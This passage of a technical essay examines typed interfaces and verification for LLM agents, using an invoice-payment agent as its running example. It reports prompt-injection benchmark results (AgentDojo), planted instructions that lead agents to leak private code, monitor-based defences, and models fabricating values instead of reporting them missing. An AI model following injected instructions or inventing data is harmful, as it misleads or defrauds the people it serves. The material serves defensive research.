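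A second outage, seventeen days later, supports the case for option types more directly. Cloudflare (2025) reports that code in Lua, a language without compile-time type checks, tried to use an object that did not exist. The mistake had gone unnoticed for years and then disrupted about 28% of the company's web traffic for 25 minutes. Cloudflare says that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error, and its Rust replacement for the same code did not fail. In the first outage, a programmer's `unwrap()` had bypassed this protection. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the remedy, a company rule against `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, which AI code reviewers enforce.

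*Default values* are more dangerous for payments because nothing crashes. Rust's `unwrap_or` replaces a missing value with one the programmer supplies, and `unwrap_or_default` uses the type's standard value, which is 0 for a number in an example from the Linux kernel's *Enum core::option::Option*. Rust's documentation recommends both as alternatives to `unwrap()`. But if a model has correctly returned no due date instead of assuming thirty days, a single call to `unwrap_or` can add the thirty days anyway, and the result is an ordinary `Date` with no record of where it came from.

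A *catch-all branch*, written `_` in Rust, handles every case that the programmer has not named. If `pay` had a catch-all that sent the supplier a query about the due date, the new `Illegible` case would go there without a compile error, and the supplier would get a query about a date printed clearly on the original. The documentation of L4, Legalese's language for writing legal rules, warns that a catch-all switches off the missing-case warning even for cases added later. For some rules, L4's check for missing cases also stops without a warning once the analysis needs more than 10,000 steps.

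Other languages offer weaker checks. Microsoft's *Exhaustive Pattern Matching*, a training text for C# programmers who are learning Rust, notes that a C# `switch` expression can omit a case, an error that Rust would catch before the program runs. Haskell's compiler warns about missing cases, but a team can ignore the warning. Developers write many agents in Python, which does not check for missing cases without a separate type checker.

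### A model call can fail to return any case

A function declared as `extract_due_date(letter) -> DueDate` is supposed to return one of three cases for every letter. If it calls a model, it can't guarantee that, because the service may never respond, the model may refuse, or the output may be cut off at the token limit. In a sample refusal from OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the finish reason is "stop", the same as for a completed reply. A program that checks only the finish reason would then look for a record that isn't there.

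The assumptions in formal work on agents can hide this problem. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) defines a small typed language for describing agents and proves in Coq, a proof checker, that a well-typed agent either produces a value of its declared type or fails an explicit check. Liu also proves that an agent loop with a limit of n rounds ends after at most n. Both proofs assume that every call to a model or tool is a total function, meaning that it always returns a result. Liu acknowledges that timeouts and rate limits can break this assumption in real services. If a call never returns, the loop never ends, even if it has a limit on rounds.

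The round limit is an old device. Turner mentions it as a "sledge-hammer" for making a function total. The function takes an extra number as input, counts down at each step and stops at zero. Under λ_A's rules, a loop that runs out of rounds returns whatever value it holds. That value has the same type as a completed answer, so the next component can't distinguish an exhausted agent from a successful one by the type alone. A sum type with the cases `Finished` and `OutOfRounds` would separate them.

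Liu also built a checker for agent configuration files. One of its checks warns if a router, which sends each request to one of several agents, has no default branch for requests that fit none of them. The checker reported at least one error of some kind in 94.1% of 835 configurations from GitHub. But when Liu inspected 50 of the reported errors by hand, 23 were false alarms, because Python code or an environment setting supplied the missing part. Once the checker could also read the Python code, 22 of the 23 false alarms disappeared. Completeness checks generally have this weakness, because an agent's logic is often spread over files that no single checker reads.

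For the payment agent, the developer can put the failures into the return type:

```rust
enum CallFailure { TimedOut, Refused, CutOff }

fn extract_due_date(letter: &Letter) -> Result<DueDate, CallFailure>
```

The code around the model call sets a time limit and returns `TimedOut` when the limit expires, so the function now returns a value even if the model doesn't respond. `TimedOut` has to stay separate from `NotStated` because it describes the call, not the letter. If a developer merged them, an outage at the model's provider would make the company ask suppliers for due dates that their letters already state.

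## The case for letting only verified values reach actions

A sum type lets the model report a missing date, but the model can still return `Found` with a date it made up. The compiler accepts this because an invented date has the same type as a real one. Advocates of verified types therefore want the payment tool to accept only a type that unchecked values cannot have. Programming languages offer two ways to build such a type. A *refinement type* attaches a logical condition to an ordinary type, and the compiler must prove the condition wherever the program uses the value. An *abstract type* hides how its values are made, so only approved functions can create them.

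### Refinement types

The usual first example is division. If a function divides one integer by another, an ordinary type system lets it receive zero as the divisor, since zero is an integer. A refinement type excludes it:

{ν : int | ν ≠ 0}

This is the type of all integers ν that are not zero. Fonseca, in *AeonBox*, shows how it works in Aeon, a language with such types. Aeon's compiler rejects `divide 4 0`. It also rejects a program that reads a number `z` from the user and computes `divide 4 z`, because `z` might be zero. But it accepts this version:

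```
if z = 0 then 0 else divide 4 z
```

The program reaches the `else` branch only when z ≠ 0, so the compiler may assume z ≠ 0 there. It must then prove that if z ≠ 0 and ν = z, then ν ≠ 0. It passes this statement to an *SMT solver*, an automatic prover for logical conditions on numbers and similar data, which searches for a counterexample where z ≠ 0, ν = z and ν = 0. No integers satisfy all three conditions, so the division is safe for every input. Without the branch, the compiler could not assume z ≠ 0, and z = 0 would be a counterexample.

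The accepted program still returns 0 when `z` is zero, which is as arbitrary as Turner's rule that 0/0 = 0. The refinement prevents division by zero but doesn't restrict what the other branch does.

Early versions of this idea required programmers to add many conditions by hand. In one set of benchmark programs, these conditions made up 31% of the text. *Liquid Types* (Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala, 2008) cut that to under 1%. Its tool infers most conditions from a short list of templates, such as "at least 0" and "less than the length of this array", and keeps the strongest combination that the solver can prove. The tool also found a bug in an open-source library, in a function whose safety check was too weak. The method rejects some safe programs, and the programmer then has to add a template or a run-time check.

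For the supplier's letter, a refinement can express the company's limit of 5,000 euros:

{ν : int | 0 < ν ∧ ν ≤ 5000}

The compiler can't know what amount the model will return, but it can establish that the program tests the amount before paying:

```
if 0 < amount && amount <= 5000
  then pay amount
  else ask_staff amount
```

If the developer forgets the first half of the test, the solver finds a counterexample such as −1,240 and the code does not compile. The test still runs on each letter at run time, and the type guarantees that every path to the payment tool includes it.

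Conditions can also relate two fields, for example by requiring a due date no earlier than the date of the letter. The invented 31 December meets that condition too. Excluding it would require the condition "the letter states this date", which no solver can decide by arithmetic, so some code has to check the text of the letter.

### Abstract types

An abstract type makes the program depend on that piece of code. In outline, the Rust version looks like this:

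```rust
mod verification {
    pub struct VerifiedInvoice {
        amount: Money,
        due_date: Date,
        account: Account,
    }

    pub fn verify(
        payment: ReadyPayment,
        letter: &Letter,
        suppliers: &SupplierFile,
    ) -> Result<VerifiedInvoice, Mismatch> {
        // look for the amount and the due date in the letter
        // look for the account in the supplier file
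    }
}

fn schedule_transfer(invoice: VerifiedInvoice) { /* ... */ }
```

The three fields are private to the module, so code elsewhere can't build a `VerifiedInvoice` or change the account number in one after the check. If the model invents a due date for the undated letter, `verify` doesn't find that date in the letter and returns a `Mismatch`. Passing the `ReadyPayment` straight to `schedule_transfer` causes a compile error. `verify` needs to check the account number against a source other than the letter, because a fraudulent number would match the letter it came from.

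A refinement type lets the compiler prove the condition itself, whereas an abstract type lets it prove only that the value came from `verify`. If `verify` checks poorly, the guarantee is weak, even though the type's name is just as reassuring. The advantage of an abstract type is that the check can be anything a programmer can write, including a search through a letter or a call to the bank.

### EnerJ and the problem of branches

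Researchers restricted the use of unreliable data in this way well before language models. Computer chips can use less energy if they are allowed to make occasional mistakes. A wrong pixel in an image does little harm, but a wrong byte in the file's header can make the whole image unreadable. *EnerJ* (Sampson, Dietl and colleagues, 2011) extends Java so that programmers can mark data as approximate. The compiler allows precise values to flow into approximate variables but forbids the reverse. To use an approximate result where a precise one is required, for instance when saving it, the programmer has to wrap it in `endorse(...)` and so take responsibility for that use. The researchers estimated energy savings of 10% to 50% with little loss of accuracy.

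EnerJ also closes a gap that `VerifiedInvoice` leaves open. Consider this line, in which `urgent` is the model's own reading of the letter's tone:

```rust
if urgent { schedule_transfer(invoice) }
```

Even if an invoice is verified, its payment may depend on an unverified claim. To prevent this kind of dependence, EnerJ forbids approximate values in the conditions of `if` and `while` statements unless the programmer endorses them. The rule is conservative because it applies even when the branch affects only approximate data.

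In an agent, the model chooses which tool to call next, so nearly every action depends on something unverified. Banning all such choices would make an agent impossible, so the designers of a payment system have to decide which choices must depend only on verified values.

Sampson and colleagues proved that approximate data cannot affect precise data in a small core version of the language that leaves out endorsements. Real programs need endorsements, and `endorse` checks nothing.

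### Language-based agent control

The payment example assumes the agent can reach the bank only through `schedule_transfer`. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find other ways to reach it. Zhou and colleagues address this by checking the agent's code with the same type checker as the rest of the application. In their Haskell system ELBA, each agent call gives the model a prompt and a list of permitted functions, and the program the model writes runs only if it passes the type check.

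Their main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. The policy is that every entry in the file must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The agent gets three functions, which search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to the file. The fetching function returns a `Trusted Bib`, an abstract type whose constructor is hidden in the library, and the appending function accepts nothing else. The agent can still read the entries and write code to sort them or pick the earliest, but it can't turn its own text into a `Trusted Bib`.

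Haskell's ordinary file-writing function would still accept any text. In Haskell, a program's type includes the kinds of outside effects it can have, so the developer requires a program of type `BibIO`, which allows only the three library functions. Ordinary file writing has the type `IO`, so a program that uses it fails the check. The agent may also start other agents to handle part of a task, under the same policy or a stricter one.

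Zhou and colleagues prove a theorem about this design. Call the sequence of externally visible tool calls that a program makes its *trace*. Suppose that, in the host language, every program e of type t satisfies some property P of its traces:

⊢ e : t implies P(traces(e))

The theorem states that the same implication still holds when agent calls are added to the language. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the reply and runs it. The result is an ordinary program with the same type and traces, so it already has the property. Because a generated program may contain further agent calls, the proof uses induction on how deeply the calls nest.

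The theorem requires a limit on that nesting and a type check before every generated program runs. It also assumes that the model always returns the same program for the same request, an assumption Zhou and colleagues consider harmless for the properties they study. Otherwise, the theorem holds however hostile the model is. It only carries over the host language's guarantees, so the developer has to confine agent code to a safe subset of Haskell that excludes features for bypassing them. The bibliography policy also holds only if the fetching function returns DBLP's data.

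In a test with 100 topics, the ELBA agent wrote 925 citations, none with a wrong author, year or identifier. A conventional agent with web search wrote 1,002, of which 19 had such errors. Types account for only part of the difference, because the conventional agent wrote its citations from search results and memory, and a single tool that copied entries from DBLP into the file would have prevented the same errors. The types also let the ELBA agent compute with the entries.

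### What the policies cost on the Slack tasks

A harder test used AgentDojo, a benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. Its Slack tasks simulate work in a company's messaging system. The policies rely on LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks where data came from. When an agent reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the source, which limits what it can do next. The types make every Slack operation go through LIO, which allows or blocks it at run time.

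All four models resisted the benchmark's standard attacks even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by making the compromised part of the agent carry out the attacker's instructions. They ran 735 such attempts against each model.

| Model | Resisted, no policies | Resisted, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
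| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The benchmark's automatic scoring counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks. The researchers read all 29 and found that in each the agent had only opened a fixed web address, which the policies allow.

The agents completed 67% to 76% of the tasks without policies and 40% to 48% with them, because the policies blocked legitimate work. Trouble with Haskell explains little of the drop, since type errors caused only about one retry in every eight runs of the benchmark. ELBA still did better than CaMeL, an earlier defence that writes the whole program before reading any data. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks and CaMeL completed 4 to 6, although ELBA took about three times as long.

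Losing a third or more of the completed tasks would be hard to accept if every blocked action failed. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the policies as a filter, so that actions that pass run at once and the others go to a person. With fewer requests to review, people might pay more attention to each one. Fonseca quotes a figure from Anthropic that users approve 97% of permission requests in its coding agent Claude Code, which suggests that many users approve by reflex.

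Another group's results make it less likely that typed code itself is the obstacle. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write Scala under a type system that tracks what each piece of code can access. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on customer service tasks this way than with ordinary tool calls. The one model tested on fixing software bugs scored slightly lower, at 41.7% against 43.3%. In a separate test, the agent's code could process secret files only inside a wrapper type that let nothing out. Neither of the two models leaked a secret in 131 trials. Without the wrapper, one leaked in 1.5% of trials and the other in 8.4%.

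However, few languages can support such designs. *LACUNA* (2026), another Scala system, needs a language that tracks effects or capabilities in its types and can recompile code inside a running program.

### Conditions on sessions and messages

A refinement can also describe what an agent has already done. Fonseca's AeonBox, an experimental system for agents that work with the code-hosting site GitHub, attaches a condition to the agent's session. The danger is that an agent reads private code and then, following instructions planted in a public page, publishes it. In AeonBox, reading a repository r in session s returns a new session s2 with this property:

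tainted(s2) = private(r) ∨ tainted(s)

The function that posts publicly requires a session for which `tainted` is false. If the agent's program reads a private repository and then posts, the solver can't prove that this requirement is met, so the program never starts. The session is also *linear*, meaning the program must use each session value exactly once. Otherwise, the program could keep the clean session from before the read and use it to post.

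The payment agent could use the same mechanism. Opening a supplier's letter would mark the session, and the tool that changes a supplier's bank details would run only in an unmarked session. A fraudulent letter, however persuasive, could then not lead to such a change in that session. AeonBox's protection depends on how accurate its declared types are. The GitHub functions run Python code, and Aeon does not verify their stated conditions.

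Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies refinements to tool-call messages instead. A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, and its manifest M lists the capabilities it may use, such as reading files. Every message passes through one function:

dispatch : {e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ M.caps} → Result

An envelope e is a message used to request a tool, and cap(e) is the requested capability. Metere's theorem is that if this function type-checks, no envelope with an unlisted capability reaches a tool, whatever the model does. The theorem assumes that no code bypasses the function.

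A skill that only summarises letters could then never request a payment, but one that is allowed to make payments could still pay on an invented date. This is because the condition restricts which capabilities a skill can use without checking the arguments it passes to them. Metere's released code is in JavaScript and tests each message when it arrives, so for now it provides a run-time check instead of the compile-time proof.

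### Plans that come with a proof

If each call is checked separately, a check may block the fourth step of a task after the first three have already happened. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer proposed that the model first write its whole plan as data, and that a checker approve the plan before any tool runs. He compares this with Java, which checks compiled code before executing it. The model writes the plan before reading any emails or letters, so text in them can't add a step. This also means that a plan for the supplier's letter would need to include a branch for a missing due date.

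The checker needs a precise statement of what the plan should achieve, and Meijer shows how easy it is to get that statement wrong. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete two text files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. A plan that deletes every text file would satisfy the obvious condition, that neither file exists afterwards. Meijer therefore adds a *frame condition*, which requires everything else to stay as it was. For the company, "the supplier has received 1,240 euros" is a similarly weak condition, because a plan that also pays forty other suppliers would meet it.

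AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an account of a later talk by Meijer, works through an example in the proof language Lean. A plan can read a file, delete a file or finish. The rules for proving that a plan deletes nothing cover only reading and finishing, so no such proof exists for a plan that includes a deletion. The component that executes plans accepts only a `CheckedPlan`, a plan paired with such a proof, just as the payment tool accepts only a `VerifiedInvoice`. The model may write the proof itself, because the checker examines it independently. The proof must hold no matter what is in the files the plan reads. It doesn't prevent the plan from reading files the agent should leave alone, or a faulty executor from deleting files anyway.

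*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests a system along these lines. The system checks plans with Dafny, an automatic program verifier. One of its airline rules requires any refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which is close to what the payment agent needs. A monitor also checks each tool call against the rules while the agent works. Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's agents broke no rule, while no other method kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations.

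The monitor accounts for most of that result. On the airline tasks, checking the plan reduced violations from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another. Violations remained because some plans failed full verification and the agents did not always follow their plans. Adding the monitor brought both counts to zero, which would be expected because the evaluation counts violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. The researchers wrote these rules with a model's help, checked them by hand, and corrected some errors and omissions they found while auditing the results.

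The verified plan may have helped more with completing tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks with Soteria and 64% without safeguards, whereas policies made the Slack agents complete fewer tasks. Soteria's plan gives the agent another route when the monitor blocks a call. Following the airline's rules is also part of doing the job correctly, while the Slack policies forbid some steps that a task may need. On a third set of tasks, involving files and documents, the same model's completion rate fell from 30% to 19%.

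### Right source, wrong value

Soteria's refund rule requires the amount to depend on the reservation's data. An agent that looks up the reservation and refunds double the fare satisfies this rule, and only a separate rule on the amount would stop it. The search in `verify` has a similar weakness. The supplier's letter gives no due date, but it has one date, 1 December 2026, at the top. If the model returns that as the due date and `verify` accepts any date in the letter, the company pays at once. A stricter `verify` could require a phrase such as "payable by" next to the date, but it would then reject letters that word it differently.

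A proof of this kind establishes where a value came from or which condition it meets. It does not establish that the value is right for the purpose, because that depends on what the letter means or what the user wanted, and the types contain neither. Odersky and colleagues list hallucination and logical errors among the problems their system does not try to solve. The bibliography test has the same limit, since it counted a citation as hallucinated only if the details were wrong. An agent asked for papers on differential privacy could fill the file with genuine DBLP entries about database indexing, and its program would still type-check.

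## The case that typed interfaces hide uncertainty

Suppose a model reads the due date from two scans of a supplier's letter. In the first scan, the date is fairly clearly 17 December. The second scan is worse, and the model finds 11 and 17 December almost equally likely but settles on the 17th. Both runs return `Found` with the same date, so the payment code treats them identically. Shi and colleagues call this loss of information about uncertainty *interface collapse*. They say it leads to confidence laundering, in which the next component treats the value as more certain than the model's evidence warrants.

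### Many states, one value

Their argument represents the model's state, just before it commits, as a probability distribution π over possible outputs. The interface is a function Φ that turns π into a single output, such as the most probable one. In their example, an agent has to choose one of three search queries:

| State | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 |
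| Near-tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 |

The *entropy* of a distribution, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out it is. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.23 for the confident state and 1.10 for the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options. The search tool receives the same query either way, so checking the query alone cannot show which state produced it, just as checking the payment record alone could not show whether the letter was dated.

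Running the model again on the same input can recover some of the lost information, but it requires extra calls. Shi and colleagues measure uncertainty this way in their experiment.

They also argue that a tidy format encourages trust. In one of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent reports only that Zimmer composed it and was born in Germany. That summary is ordinary prose, so confidence laundering can happen without a schema. Free text allows a model to express doubt but doesn't ensure that it will.

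Across all the models tested, later components were less overconfident when an uncertainty signal came with the output. This supports sending a signal, but it doesn't show that a JSON field leads to more trust than the same claim in a sentence, because the comparison varied the signal and not the format.

### Recovering doubt from hidden states

Shi and colleagues tested how much uncertainty different handoffs preserve. They gave a small model, Qwen-1.5B, 600 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several sources. For each question, the model wrote a search query, read the web results and answered, repeating the whole process 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is high when the answers are spread across many groups.

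They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from the model's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute) whether a question had high entropy. Probes on later layers did better than those on earlier ones. The benchmark's difficulty labels could not replace the probes, because 78% of easy questions, 82% of medium ones and 77% of hard ones had high uncertainty.

In the main comparison, a predictor received the answer plus one of several signals. *AUROC* is the chance that the predictor ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

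| What the next component receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures look better than they are. About 79% of the questions had high uncertainty, so if the comparison used the same labels, a predictor that always answered "uncertain" would be about as accurate as the one that read a description. The AUROC figures are more informative, and they suggest that a single number loses much of what the model's state contains.

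However, the predictors were meant to detect unstable answers, not wrong ones. If a model assumes thirty days for every undated letter, its answer is stable, so this measure would class the invented date as certain.

### What it costs to pass on an internal state

Shi and colleagues propose attaching *latent uncertainty* to each handoff in a form that the next component can use. Latent uncertainty is information about doubt that the model's internal state contains but its output leaves out. The simplest design uses a probe to turn the hidden state into a risk score, which reduces the uncertainty to a number again. A richer design adds a few vectors to the next model's input. The richest passes on some of the first model's activations or its stored results for earlier tokens.

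All three designs need access to the model's internals, which a company that calls a commercial service may not have. The two richer designs also need a receiving model that can interpret the vectors. A payment tool written in ordinary code can't use them, and an auditor can't read them to find out why a payment went ahead. Shi and colleagues accept these drawbacks and suggest adding a readable summary where people need to inspect the decision. They also acknowledge that scores, text and explicit schemas are useful when the risk is simple.

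Their proposal resembles sum types more than the argument against interfaces might suggest. They want a handoff to convey the kind of doubt, because an ambiguous request calls for a question and thin evidence calls for another search. `NotStated` and `Conflicting` already do this for due dates. A case label doesn't convey the degree of doubt, such as how close the model came to reading the date as 11 December.

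### A type can carry a distribution

The reply from type theory is that Φ loses information because it returns a single value, and a type can hold more than one. In *Uncertain〈T〉*, Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2014) introduced a type whose values are probability distributions, with phone apps in mind. They examined 100 popular apps on each of two phone systems. GPS was used by 22 apps on one system and 40 on the other, but only one app, from Pizza Hut, acted on the reported error.

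Ignoring the error matters most when a program makes a decision. Suppose a system issues a ticket whenever `Speed > 60`. If its GPS is accurate to 4 metres, a driver going 57 miles per hour has a 32% chance of getting a ticket from random error alone.

With `Uncertain<T>`, arithmetic on distributions produces new distributions, so a speed calculated from two uncertain positions is uncertain too. The comparison `Speed > 60` then yields a probability instead of true or false. A plain `if` takes the branch when that probability exceeds 50%, and a developer can require stronger evidence by writing `(Speed > 60).Pr(0.9)`. The program evaluates the condition by drawing samples in batches until a statistical test reaches a result or the number of samples reaches a limit.

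During a 15-minute walk, an ordinary program would have reported a running pace for 30 seconds. Testing an uncertain speed with a plain `if` cut that to 4 seconds.

The 50% default would be dangerous for payments, because if a developer forgot to set a threshold, the program would pay on any date that was more likely right than wrong. The test can also be inconclusive, in which case neither `A < B` nor `A >= B` passes. The program then needs a branch for insufficient evidence, but the C# compiler doesn't require one.

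Obtaining the distribution is a harder problem. Bornholt and colleagues leave that to experts, who can derive the error of a GPS reading from a known model, but there is no comparable formula for the error in a language model's reading of a letter.

Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, build a distribution by running a sequence of model calls several times and weighting each run by checks that the developer adds. In their example, a model writes a function for a number sequence. Three of five runs produced the same wrong function and only one was right, so a majority vote would have failed. Weighting the runs by the same model's verdict on each plan, given in a separate call, and by a code checker's warnings gave the right function a probability of 0.9999. That number depends on how the developer scores the checks, and it doesn't mean that such functions are right 9,999 times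 in 10,000.

Repeated runs may also understate doubt. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability. Every model tested behaved roughly like a switch: it almost never answered "1" when the requested probability was below one half, and almost always did when it was above. If models' own uncertainty affects their answers in a similar way, a model that assigns 17 December a slightly higher probability than any other date might return it in every run.

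### Turn and its confidence operator

*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) presents a programming language in which calling a model is a typed operation. The developer declares a record type, such as `Invoice`, and writes `infer Invoice { prompt }`. The compiler derives a schema from the type, and the runtime checks the reply against it, retrying up to three times by default before raising an error. Kizito proves that if the call succeeds, every field has its declared type.

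Turn also attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to the result, which the program can read with `confidence invoice`. The number comes from the model provider, either as token probabilities or as an explicit score. Token probabilities can be misleading when the provider enforces a schema, because renormalising can turn 6% into 60%, as it did for the letter's tone.

If the provider reports nothing, Turn uses 0.5. A program can't distinguish this default from a reported 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject every result from such a provider, and a threshold of 0.4 would accept them all.

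The program can also ignore the confidence altogether, because reading a field works the same way whether or not anyone has checked it. In this respect Turn is weaker than an option type, which makes the programmer unpack the value first. A stricter design could withhold the date until the program sets a threshold:

```rust
match due_date.at_least(0.995) {
    Some(date) => schedule_transfer(invoice, date),
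    None => ask_staff(invoice),
}
```

Kizito's main example shows how uncertainty can disappear even in Turn, a language with a confidence operator. An agent assesses an investment, and if its confidence is below 0.7, the program substitutes the verdict "FAIR". Ordinary values in Turn have a confidence of 1.0, so a component that checked the substitute's confidence would get 1.0, even though no analysis produced that verdict.

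Turn's rules for combining confidences are also rough. When Turn adds two values, it multiplies their confidences, which is correct only if their errors are independent. For a logical "and", it takes the smaller confidence, which is the highest possible probability that both claims are true. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, it gives 0.5, but the probability would be 0.45 if the claims were independent. Kizito's tests confirm that Turn follows these rules, but they don't measure how often results with a given confidence are right.

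### Four things that can cross an interface

A model can also write out the alternatives itself. In one prompt, *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) asks for a JSON list of candidate answers, including "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) instead lets the model rate each option separately, so low ratings for every option can express general doubt, and several high ratings can mean that several options are plausible. JSON Schema can require the list, but checking that the probabilities add up to 1 takes extra code.

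| What crosses | What the program can do | What it leaves out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case label, such as `Found` | Choose a branch | How strong the evidence is | A list of useful cases |
| Confidence number | Compare it with a threshold | The reason for the doubt | A number that predicts correctness |
| Distribution or alternatives | Show staff "11 or 17 December" | Options that nobody listed | A sound source of probabilities |
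| Internal state | Give it to a compatible model | A meaning that people can read | Access to the model's internals |

A program can combine these, for example by adding a confidence and a list of alternatives to `Found`. It must then be clear what each number refers to. Xia and colleagues point out that an uncertainty signal can change meaning as it moves through a system. A score of 0.98 might express confidence that the model read the date correctly, but a later component might treat it as confidence that the payment is safe, even though the letter could be a forgery. A field called `date_matches_letter` is harder to misread this way than one called `confidence`.

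### When to pay without review

How much confidence the company needs depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. Suppose a wrong payment costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 5 euros, and a reviewer catches every error. If p is the probability that the payment is correct, paying without review has an expected cost of 1,000(1 − p). That is below 5 only if

p > 1 − 5/1,000 = 0.995.

A bare `Found` label can't show whether a particular payment passes this threshold. If 97% of the payments labelled `Found` are correct, paying them all without review would cost an average of 30 euros each, so the company should review them all, for 5 euros each.

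Now suppose an accurate score shows that nine in ten of these payments are 99.9% likely to be correct and the rest about 71%. The company can pay the first group at an expected cost of 1 euro each and review the others. The average cost falls to 1.40 euros, although the model makes as many mistakes as before.

The threshold applies to the whole payment. If four fields must all be right and their errors are independent, each field needs about a 99.87% probability of being right. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, a review is worth less, so the threshold for the whole payment falls slightly, to about 99.4%.

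### Whether confidence fields can be trusted

A confidence score is *calibrated* if values with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other score. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the results into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The *Brier score* is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

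A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't distinguish correct values from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that is right 80% of the time can achieve an ECE of zero by always reporting 80%. The company can't use identical scores to choose which payments to review. It needs correct values to score higher than wrong ones, and AUROC measures how often they do.

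Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested several signals on 267 invoice fields that GPT-4o had extracted, about 73% of them correctly:

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Confidence that the model states | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.183 |
| Combined score | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
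| Combined score, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 | 0.094 |

The combined score draws on evidence outside the model's answer, such as how legible the scan is. It also compares two readings of the document. In one call, the model is asked for each field by name and tends to invent values for missing ones. In the other, it lists what it finds on the page and tends to overlook things.

Recalibration fits a rule that converts each score into the success rate observed at that level. Because the rule never reverses the order of two scores, it can correct a generally overconfident model, but it can't make poor scores better at separating right values from wrong ones. The company may also have to refit the rule after changing the prompt. *DirEAG* (2026) fits a separate correction for each style of prompt, because asking a model to be cautious or confident can shift the scale of its answers.

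The position of the confidence field may also matter. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 0.91 when given with the answer and 0.87 when requested afterwards. In both cases, it was less well calibrated than an external checker's score.

A test by the Singapore bank OCBC comes closest to the payment agent. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models read invoices and advertising orders and return JSON with a value and a confidence for each field. The stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74. In one case, a model mistook a document's print time for its issue date and reported a confidence of 0.94. Agreement among repeated runs was no better overall, because the models often repeated the same mistake.

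Jin and colleagues also built a combined score from the scan, the usual position of each field on similar documents, validation rules and a second model's answer. It gave the misread date a probability of 0.08. They used documents with known answers to choose a threshold that would keep errors among the accepted fields below a target. At a target of 10%, the models' stated confidence let the bank accept at most 7% of fields without review. The combined score with both models raised that to 49–72%, depending on the documents.

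With a 5% target, the range fell to between 28% and 68%. The payment company can tolerate only 0.5%, a tenth of the strictest target in that test. The models in both studies reported confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, so they couldn't express 99.5%.

Kumar's best result was 99.1% accuracy on the most confident 80% of fields. That is about two errors in 214 fields, too few to tell whether the true accuracy is 98% or 99.5%. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.5% of its unreviewed payments are wrong, the company would have to check about 600 of them and find no errors.

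## Whether models say "unknown" when the schema allows it

A `NotStated` case protects the company only if the model selects it when a letter gives no date. In each of two experiments from 2026, many models gave a concrete answer even though the format let them decline.

### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asks thirteen models about material that does not contain the answer. The main inputs are 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text. The question is how people reacted, and a model can describe the content of the replies only by inventing it. Usman calls such inputs *unanswerable by construction*. A short program can score the JSON answers by looking for concrete values, so nobody has to judge each one.

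Each version uses the same input and question but a different output format. In one, the model answers in two to four sentences of prose. In another, it fills in a schema with escape values (`insufficient_evidence` for enums, null for text and lists). In the last, the schema has no escape values and requires a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a fabrication. Most cells are based on 40 trials.

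| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
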